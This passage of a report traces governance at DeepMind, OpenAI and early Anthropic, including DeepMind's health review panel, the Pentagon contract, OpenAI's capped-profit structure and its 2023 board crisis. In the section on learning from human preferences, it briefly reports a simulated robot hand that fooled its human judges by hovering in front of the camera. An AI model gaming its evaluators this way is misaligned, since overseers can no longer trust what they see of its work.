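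By 2018 DeepMind and Google had a term sheet, which lawyers normally still have to turn into a binding contract. Under it, Google would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year, or roughly four times DeepMind's 2017 loss. The plan would have removed Google's control as an owner but left DeepMind dependent on Google for most of its income. A well-drafted contract might have stopped Google from using the payments as leverage, but the founders would have had to enforce it against the company that paid their staff.

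DeepMind told its staff in 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. Google had little reason to give way, since it was DeepMind's sole shareholder. The founders' main threat was to leave and take researchers with them, but Alphabet could make leaving expensive. A source suggested to Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their full payment from the sale. OpenAI's founders had also fallen out over control in 2017, so such disputes were not unique to London or to labs with a distant owner.

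Hassabis later thought that governance structures do not produce safety. The ethics board's history partly supports this view, because a carefully drafted agreement did not keep its members on the same side for even four months. Any board also depends on its members' judgement in a crisis, which nobody can write into a constitution.

But Project Mario is poor evidence for his conclusion. The founders failed to get an independent board, so nobody found out whether one would have worked. Hassabis also had an interest in that conclusion, because his decision to stay on as chief executive under Google's ownership is easier to justify if such a board would have made no difference. A better test is DeepMind's health division, which had a body of independent outsiders for more than two years.

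### The health panel

In July 2015, DeepMind started working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS). It built Streams, a phone app to alert doctors and nurses when a patient's blood tests suggest sudden kidney damage. The app ran a standard NHS formula and used no AI, but it needed the records of identifiable patients. DeepMind announced an Independent Review Panel in February 2016, when it set up a health division under Suleyman.

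DeepMind gave the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel considerable freedom. The nine reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts at the company's expense, according to the panel's second annual report (2018). Their one fixed duty was to publish a report each year. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that DeepMind had picked people who "could be angry and critical".

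DeepMind created the panel more because of its work with the NHS than because of its beliefs about AGI. It set up no comparable body for its game-playing programs or its basic research. The health division's customers were public hospitals, which hold records on most of the population and answer to ministers, regulators and the press. A Californian company selling software to private hospitals would also have faced privacy law, but it would not have been dealing with a single national service that much of the public regards as its own. The panel's members knew of only one similar arrangement, at Yoti, a digital identity company also based in London.

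The panel was already more than a year old when Britain's data protection regulator ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law by giving DeepMind patient details for testing, so DeepMind was not simply reacting to a scandal. After the ruling, DeepMind conceded that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules on patient data. It said it had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians, not as something that had to be accountable to patients and the public.

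The 2018 report's most important criticism concerned Google. The reviewers asked whether Alphabet could one day order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change if the current managers left. The law would still bind the company, but its voluntary promises went further, and the reviewers wondered whether these "could all be ended". They recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

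The reviewers also found the company's assurances about data imprecise. DeepMind's website stated that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, yet its breast-screening project used Google's cloud storage. The reviewers accepted that the storage was secure but asked DeepMind to explain what "connected" meant. They complained that DeepMind had not said publicly how it would make money, and warned that hospitals could become locked into its systems. BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) adds that Suleyman had given the panel's chair, the former MP Julian Huppert, assurances about independence from Alphabet.

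DeepMind's reply avoided the panel's hardest recommendation, which concerned the company's non-binding promises. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) promised more clarity about the contracts that left hospitals in full control of their data, but those contracts were already binding. King offered no way to protect the non-binding promises from Alphabet.

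Five months later, in November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind Health into its own health division, as the panel had feared. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, which Hodson learned through freedom of information requests that were possible because the hospitals were public bodies. DeepMind said that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. Julia Powles, a researcher who had long criticised the project, called the merger "trust demolition", according to Kahn (2018) in *Google Merges DeepMind Health App With Other AI Efforts*.

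The panel ended with the merger. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* reproduces a statement that called the panel "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and said it no longer suited a global effort. The panel had existed because DeepMind worked with a British public service, and Google dropped it after deciding to run the work from elsewhere.

Some people thought the panel had been too weak from the start. Mike Bracken, a member who had run the British government's digital service, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. He had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this.

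The panel's rules partly support Bracken. Its members could publish criticism but could not block a contract or dismiss a manager. They were unpaid at first and later agreed to a fee of £6,157 a year. DeepMind's head of applied AI, whose division the panel was reviewing, had the final decision on new members. Members agreed to give DeepMind five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

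Huppert argued that the arrangement was more radical than what Bracken wanted, because a director owes the company confidentiality and the reviewers did not. This is a reasonable defence of the panel as a source of information. The reviewers commissioned a legal opinion and a security audit, and DeepMind dealt with the minor weaknesses the audit found. DeepMind also published more hospital contracts after the panel recommended it. These improvements came from a governance structure, which counts against the broad form of Hassabis's view. But the reviewers could only persuade, so although they identified the exact risk from Alphabet in June 2018, they could not prevent it in November.

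The evidence therefore better supports a narrower version of his view, that a structure the owner can abolish will not restrain the owner. This claim favors a stronger structure, such as the one the founders sought in Project Mario, at least as much as it favors trusting the people in charge.

### Hassabis becomes chairman

Without such a structure, DeepMind's independence rested largely on Hassabis. Hodson observed in 2019 that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, which gave him some power over the parent company as long as they stayed loyal. That protection weakened on 5 August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (9to5Google, 2026) quotes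 a note to staff in which he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that getting the next steps right was critical.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president, and Google did not appoint another chief executive. He works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers described this as a shift of power away from London. One called it a "small step" in a gradual trend, and another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

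Google denied that power was moving to Mountain View. A spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would remain in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Most of this is compatible with the engineers' account, since senior people can remain in London while the person who decides daily priorities works in California. The engineers were few and anonymous, but Kavukcuoglu's change of role is public, and the move away from a separate chief executive supports their account.

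Competition is the most likely reason for the timing. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was meant to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, had missed several release dates by August, and engineers blamed Google for neglecting coding. One said that Google usually responded to poor performance with a large reorganisation. Ownership made the change possible, but Google had owned DeepMind for twelve years without removing the post of chief executive, so ownership does not explain why the change came in 2026.

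The reorganisation also casts doubt on the belief that good people matter more than good structures. In 2018 the health panel asked how much a new chief executive could change if the current one left. The same question now applies to all of DeepMind. Hassabis may still have great influence as chairman, but that depends on Pichai's willingness to listen.

### The Pentagon contract

By then the promise about weapons was already under strain. In 2018, after a backlash against Project Maven, a contract with the US military, Google had made a public pledge of its own not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that language in February 2025. By that time DeepMind had merged with Google's Californian AI lab, and the combined group built the Gemini models that Google sold to customers, so a promise about the technology of a small London company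 had become hard to apply.

In April 2026 Google signed a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the US government named Google among eight companies with such agreements. Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, did not accept these terms. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider.

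Google said the work served national security and that it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". The disagreement is over whether saying what AI should do limits a customer whose contract allows every lawful use.

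Alex Turner, who worked on DeepMind's safety team in the Bay Area, tried to stop the deal from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes approaching Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and writing a framework of limits for government contracts that experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. Turner says that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, that nobody evaluated the framework, and that Hassabis maintained after the signing that Google's AI principles had not changed. Turner, who resigned in June, criticises building such a powerful technology on personal trust.

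This is one participant's account, and Turner left in protest, but it is still direct evidence against relying on well-placed people. The contract did not change, even though Turner had access to some of the company's most senior scientists and Dean was sympathetic enough to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### The London union drive

CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind in London voted by 98% in May 2026 to seek recognition, under which an employer agrees to negotiate with a union on behalf of a group of staff. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". The two statements are consistent because the vote was among union members, not the whole workforce, so the 98% figure gives little idea of how most employees felt.

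On 20 May Google declined to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, but offered talks through Acas, the public conciliation service. The unions could go to the Central Arbitration Committee if the talks failed, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The committee is a public body that can require an employer to recognise a union with enough support. By August the two sides disagreed about which employees should have union representation.

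The unions applied to the committee on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in *Wired*, says about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles are eligible. A CWU official complained that managers had passed the matter to human resources as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. The organisers want Google to withdraw from its agreements with the US and Israeli militaries. One of those is Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract worth roughly $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with Israel's government in 2021.

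As of 1 December, employees expected a vote soon, but neither the unions nor the committee had announced a date. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives a higher figure of 1,200 staff and reports that the union will win if more people vote for it than against. The organisers hope more than half of eligible staff will vote.

### What London gave staff that California did not

British law gave DeepMind's staff a way to make Google negotiate with them, but possibly not about what they work on, the subject they cared about most. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but other subjects need its agreement. Google used almost the same words when it turned the unions down in May, according to MoneyAM's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Steinhorn reports that Google now argues staff cannot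 bargain over which contracts and technologies they work on. Google has the stronger case on the text of the law, so the organisers would probably have to use pressure to win a right to refuse work on ethical grounds.

Google's staff in California have similar legal options to the London campaigners. They too can petition a public body for a union election, and a union that wins can bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. As in Britain, an employer can usually keep decisions about its products and customers out of the talks. Only a small share of Google's US employees have joined the Alphabet Workers Union, which campaigns across the company without formal recognition.

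Britain makes organising easier in some respects. A new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross. American employers can generally keep outside organisers off their property. British employees with two years' service can also challenge an unfair dismissal, whereas employment in California is at will by default, meaning employers can end it without giving a reason. These protections matter to employees deciding whether to criticise a military contract in public.

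California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so a dissatisfied researcher there can join a rival the next day, while British courts will uphold a reasonable restriction. DeepMind's contracts also barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had helped with the union campaign, made the clause public after resigning over military work in October 2026. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, her objection was to current contracts and did not rest on speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Liguori found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. The publicity had an effect before the union had won a vote, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause.

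Distance from headquarters also helped make DeepMind's London staff a natural group for a union to represent, because they worked in one place, under one country's law, and still thought of themselves as belonging to DeepMind as well as to Google. Their skills were hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that losing staff is a major concern for DeepMind's human resources team. But the same distance kept them away from the decision. Turner, in California, could at least have lunch with Google's chief scientist, while staff in London had to put their case to executives eight time zones away.

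One DeepMind employee offered Steinhorn a cultural explanation, suggesting that people in the United States worry more about AI's existential risk than about contracts with war departments. Google's record does not fit this explanation well. The backlash against Project Maven in 2018 came largely from its American workforce and won a public pledge without union recognition. Turner, a safety researcher in the Bay Area, resigned over the Pentagon deal four months before Liguori did. The London organisers took inspiration from a leaderless student movement in Serbia. Staff in both places objected to military work, but those in London had a legal procedure for organising, which they hope employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will also use.

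## OpenAI in San Francisco

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the Californian start-up accelerator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. He wanted someone to get there before Google, which had owned DeepMind for more than a year. Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked.

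A month later Altman suggested that five people should decide how to use whatever the lab built: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He also wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to everything. The group of five was never formed, though some of Moskovitz's money later went to OpenAI indirectly.

Many of these emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, though each side picked the ones that helped its case. OpenAI (2024) published a selection under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

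OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Musk had suggested the figure three weeks earlier, when he told his co-founder Greg Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI received far less. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) repeats OpenAI's count of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

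The founders talked about DeepMind constantly. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to all of OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. Musk, who had hosted DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX that August, wrote in February 2016 that the London lab was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared that one company, or one man, would control AGI. OpenAI's earliest promises therefore dealt more with the distribution of power than with the technical problem of keeping a machine under control. Altman did plan one safety rule, telling Musk in November 2015 that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

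The Bay Area's most obvious contribution to OpenAI was staff. Ilya Sutskever came from Google in Mountain View, Andrej Karpathy from Stanford and John Schulman from the University of California, Berkeley. The non-profit form depended less on location, since Altman planned to register OpenAI in Delaware, as founders anywhere in the United States can. Musk questioned the non-profit form even then and suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside. In 2015 donors could afford to support a few dozen researchers, so the founders' ideals did not yet conflict with their need for money.

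### The people who worried about AGI

Altman knew some of the local safety community before he wrote to Musk. Early in 2015 he published a two-part blog post, *Machine intelligence*, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. Amodei was an AI researcher at the Sunnyvale lab of the Chinese company Baidu and would later lead OpenAI's safety work. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder that gave away Moskovitz's money, and would later join OpenAI's board. Muehlhauser directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. These acknowledgements are the most direct link between the network and OpenAI's founding, but they don't show that location mattered, since people can read a draft from anywhere.

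The institute was small and worked mostly on mathematical theory, which OpenAI never took up. It mattered more as a meeting place. Paul Christiano, one of OpenAI's first safety researchers, wrote papers with its staff while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The university's own AI safety centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, opened in August 2016, slightly too late to influence OpenAI's founding. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, started it with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

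Several of these organisations had moved to the Bay Area from elsewhere. The institute began in Atlanta and moved west in 2005. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, left New York for San Francisco in 2013, after it started working with Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The safety community may have gathered around San Francisco because the AI researchers and the technology fortunes were already there, in which case the local ideas and the local money have a common cause.

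### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky joined the board and, with one other director, was to oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money. The grant was still more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI said it had received from all its donors.

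The published write-up disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both by then at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

A month later, Benjamin Hoffman's blog post *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else from the deal. Hoffman concluded that it was getting an endorsement, because a respected funder was presenting OpenAI as a safety project and, by his count, giving it more than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. One commenter, a friend of the person who most closely linked the two organisations, replied that Hoffman was making too much of the social side.

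The shared house makes it hard to call this an arm's-length decision. It also supports the idea that place matters, because few funders live with the people they fund, and these could only because they were all in the same city. But the ties probably did more to decide which lab got the money than to create Karnofsky's concern about AI risk. He had criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reasoning at length in 2012, and in 2016 he explained publicly why he had since come to take AI risk much more seriously.

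### How the community reproduces itself

Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist, kept meeting this community as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that its members were tightly clustered but not mainstream, and that some who wore effective altruist merchandise said they disagreed with parts of the philosophy but liked the community. She decided to study the community because of the rise of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who put large sums into the movement before his exchange collapsed in 2022.

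Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton studied how the community develops and sustains itself. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), analyses the community's practices in four areas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that each practice reinforced the others.

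Valenzuela and Harding (2024), summarizing Ahmed's findings in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe four factors that support AI safety research. The AI Alignment Forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, so it does much of the job of an academic journal, but faster. Forecasts that powerful AI is coming soon give people a reason to work on safety, and more people join whenever progress beats the forecasts. Lab employees and staff at non-profits funded by effective altruists write much of the research. Prizes attract outsiders but matter less than the other three factors.

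Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the same separation from universities as a trade-off in which researchers shed academia's baggage but perhaps also some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), by Ahmed's group, found that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation. The Open Philanthropy grant fits that description well.

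The study is less useful for deciding whether San Francisco mattered, because it describes the community around 2022, seven years after OpenAI began, and does not compare cities. Most of the practices it identifies also work online. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement who now criticises it, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of the same beliefs about superintelligence. If Torres is right, people in London held those beliefs too, and the Bay Area's advantage was the number of believers living near a lab and each other.

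### The first safety team

OpenAI recruited its first safety staff locally, which DeepMind mostly had not done. Amodei joined in 2016 from Google's AI lab in Mountain View, and Christiano came from Berkeley shortly afterwards. That June they had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned worries about advanced AI into practical research questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase. The paper's six authors worked at Google's lab, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, all within about an hour's drive of one another.

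The team's best-known early work, however, was a joint project with DeepMind in London. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) has three authors from OpenAI (Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown) and three from DeepMind (Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg). They wanted to train a program to do something that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a numerical reward. A hand-written reward is risky because a program will maximise exactly what the formula measures, even in ways its designers would hate.

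Their method runs in a loop:

1. The program tries things out in a simulated world, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips side by side and picks the one closer to the goal. The person can also call it a tie or skip the pair.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of behaviour a score.
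4. The program practises by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted score as its reward, and produces new clips for people to judge.

In the third step, let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the scores the reward model gives to two clips, each added up over the whole clip. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. To save effort, the researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people mainly about pairs the models disagreed on.

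People had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. On simulated robot tasks, it learned nearly as well from 700 comparisons as it did with access to the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The program learned most of them to some degree but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

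The experiments also exposed a weakness that still worries safety researchers. One simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the person judging as if it were holding the ball. The method rewards whatever people approve of, which is a problem if a system can do things they cannot check.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback became one of the most commercially important techniques in AI. OpenAI used a version of it to make its language models follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. Valenzuela and Harding point out that the result depends heavily on whose preferences a company collects. Research that began as safety work ended up making OpenAI's product sell, so in this case the company's local ideas also served its later need for revenue.

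### From open research to GPT-2

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Within a month, its founders had privately agreed that this openness would not last. On 2 January 2016, an acquaintance sent Musk an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex, which warned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps the least careful developer. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the technology, and that sharing the science was right for now "for recruitment purposes", to which Musk answered "Yup".

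OpenAI later cited this exchange as proof that Musk had never expected it to give AGI away. The exchange also shows how quickly an idea from the safety community reached the founders, though it reached them by email and the essay's author was then living in Michigan.

OpenAI published a clearer version in its Charter in April 2018. The Charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It also said that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that OpenAI would share more of its safety and policy research instead.

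Two months earlier the founders had been discussing a competitive reason to publish less. Karpathy, who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, warned that if OpenAI could not compete with Google and kept working in the open, it would be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Also at that time, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. Both reasons may have been sincere, but the Charter mentioned only the safety one.

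OpenAI first applied the new policy to GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs after training on eight million web pages. In February 2019 it described the model but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It released the full model nine months later.

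| Date in 2019 | Largest version released | What OpenAI said or did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the full model for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | Shared larger versions privately with researchers studying misuse and detection |
| August | 774 million | Published a report on the release so far and on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

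Many AI researchers thought the danger of GPT-2 was exaggerated. Spammers and propagandists could already write false text cheaply, and the model's output often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. Critics also complained that OpenAI had given journalists a frightening story while denying academics the means to check it. They argued that anyone with enough money could build a copy, so withholding the model would mostly hurt honest researchers with small budgets. Two Brown University graduates tested that argument in August by releasing their own version of the full model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing time to train.

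OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and argued that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing dangerous work. The delay produced some useful research, including a study of how convincing people found articles by each version and a program that detected about 95% of the full model's text. The critics seem to have been right about GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI has the better case on the precedent, because it is better to work out a procedure before a model is dangerous enough to need one.

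Money is an unlikely motive for the delay, because OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019 and eventually gave away the full model. From 2020, however, it charged customers to use its next major language model, GPT-3, through its own servers, and it never released the parameters. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI kept even its size secret, citing safety and "the competitive landscape". It did not release another open-weight language model until August 2025.

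### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders decided in 2017 that donations would not be enough. In July Sutskever estimated that they could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware and would have to increase spending exponentially every year until they did. For the next year he wanted to spend only about $18 million, to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. According to Transformer, training a language model at that time took a handful of such chips, which a university could afford. The founders therefore needed billions partly because they expected AGI soon and wanted to build it before Google did.

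In the summer of 2017, Musk and OpenAI's other leaders agreed to create a for-profit company, but then disagreed about who would run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive with a majority of the shares, and in September he registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose. Musk stopped the talks the same day. In January 2018 he said OpenAI was on a path of certain failure and favoured attaching it to Tesla. He left the board in February.

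Open Philanthropy was a possible alternative source of funding. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk, passed on Altman's report that Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had not committed to anything. A grant of that size would have been enormous for AI safety, but it was only about 1% of what Sutskever thought AGI might cost.

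The founders also considered selling a cryptocurrency to the public. Altman told Musk in January 2018 that members of the safety team had many concerns about it, and Musk opposed it because he thought it would ruin OpenAI's credibility. OpenAI dropped the idea. The safety team evidently had a say in how the organisation raised money, although Musk's objection alone would probably have been enough to stop the sale.

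In March 2019 OpenAI announced a compromise that let it take investment while limiting what investors could earn. It created a company, OpenAI LP, under the non-profit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit. Investors and employees had to accept in writing that the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of the board could own a stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

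A cap of 100 times the original investment is generous, because hardly any investment returns that much. It would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which was the case the founders cared about. The first backers were local and included Reid Hoffman, who was already on the board, and the venture firm Khosla Ventures. They could not supply billions, and in July 2019 Microsoft, based near Seattle, invested $1 billion. Local ideas are visible throughout the structure, but OpenAI adopted it because it needed far more capital than the local safety community had. At the end of 2020, several staff who had worked on safety left to found Anthropic.

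### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on the non-profit board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

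Many commentators described Altman's dismissal as an attempt by effective altruists to stop a company from moving too fast. Two of the four directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement, and Toner had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Over the weekend the board also sounded out Anthropic about a merger. But Sutskever, who had gathered much of the evidence against Altman, and the fourth director, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, were not part of that circle. Toner said later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it in advance about the launch of ChatGPT. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown of trust and said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. These accounts overlap, since a director who cannot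 trust what the chief executive says about safety also has reason to worry about safety.

The structure had formally worked as its designers intended, because directors with no shares had overruled the people who ran the company. It failed in practice because staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses made their threat to leave more believable. Employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. San Francisco had helped supply the people who wrote the rules, but its labour market also helped make those rules hard to enforce.

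### The restructuring and the trial

By 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares. Those who provided new funding that October could demand their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years, and in 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank could halve a planned $40 billion investment if the conversion was not finished by December. At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would no longer be in charge. In May 2025 it decided to leave the non-profit in charge after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who police charities in their states. Dozens of Californian non-profits had urged the attorneys general to intervene.

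Both officials approved a revised plan in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* explains that most of the foundation's wealth is on paper, in a 26% stake in the business. The plan removed the caps, so the foundation lost its claim to everything above them. In return, the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety matters. OpenAI also promised to stay in California.

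OpenAI restructured because it needed capital, and its non-profit kept some control because of the law. That legal protection is the clearest effect of location in OpenAI's history. Because the founders set up a charity in 2015 and based it in California, the state's attorney general could bargain over its safety rules ten years later. Had they set up an ordinary company, as Musk suggested, no attorney general would have had charitable assets to protect.

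The value of that control depends on who exercises it. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to hold to its mission, which worries watchdog groups. These directors can end up supervising their own decisions. The agreement with Delaware requires only two of the foundation's directors to be independent of the company's board.

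Musk, who by then ran a competitor, xAI, sued to undo the change. The case went to trial in April 2026 in Oakland, across the bay from OpenAI's offices. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then turned it into a business without his knowledge. The donations came to $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). According to Ruwitch (2026), Musk asked the court to remove both men, break up the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the non-profit up to $150 billion.

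On 18 May, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the claim against Microsoft was also dismissed. The verdict left OpenAI, valued at $852 billion according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), free to prepare for a stock market listing. Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court never decided whether the founders had made a binding promise in 2015 or broken one since.

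## Anthropic in San Francisco

Dario Amodei helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 as OpenAI's vice president of research, according to Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021 with his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. All of them had worked at OpenAI, and they stayed in San Francisco, so OpenAI is the closest comparison for what they did next.

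### Why the founders left

Sam Altman gave the earliest public explanation. When OpenAI announced the departure in December 2020, he wrote that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

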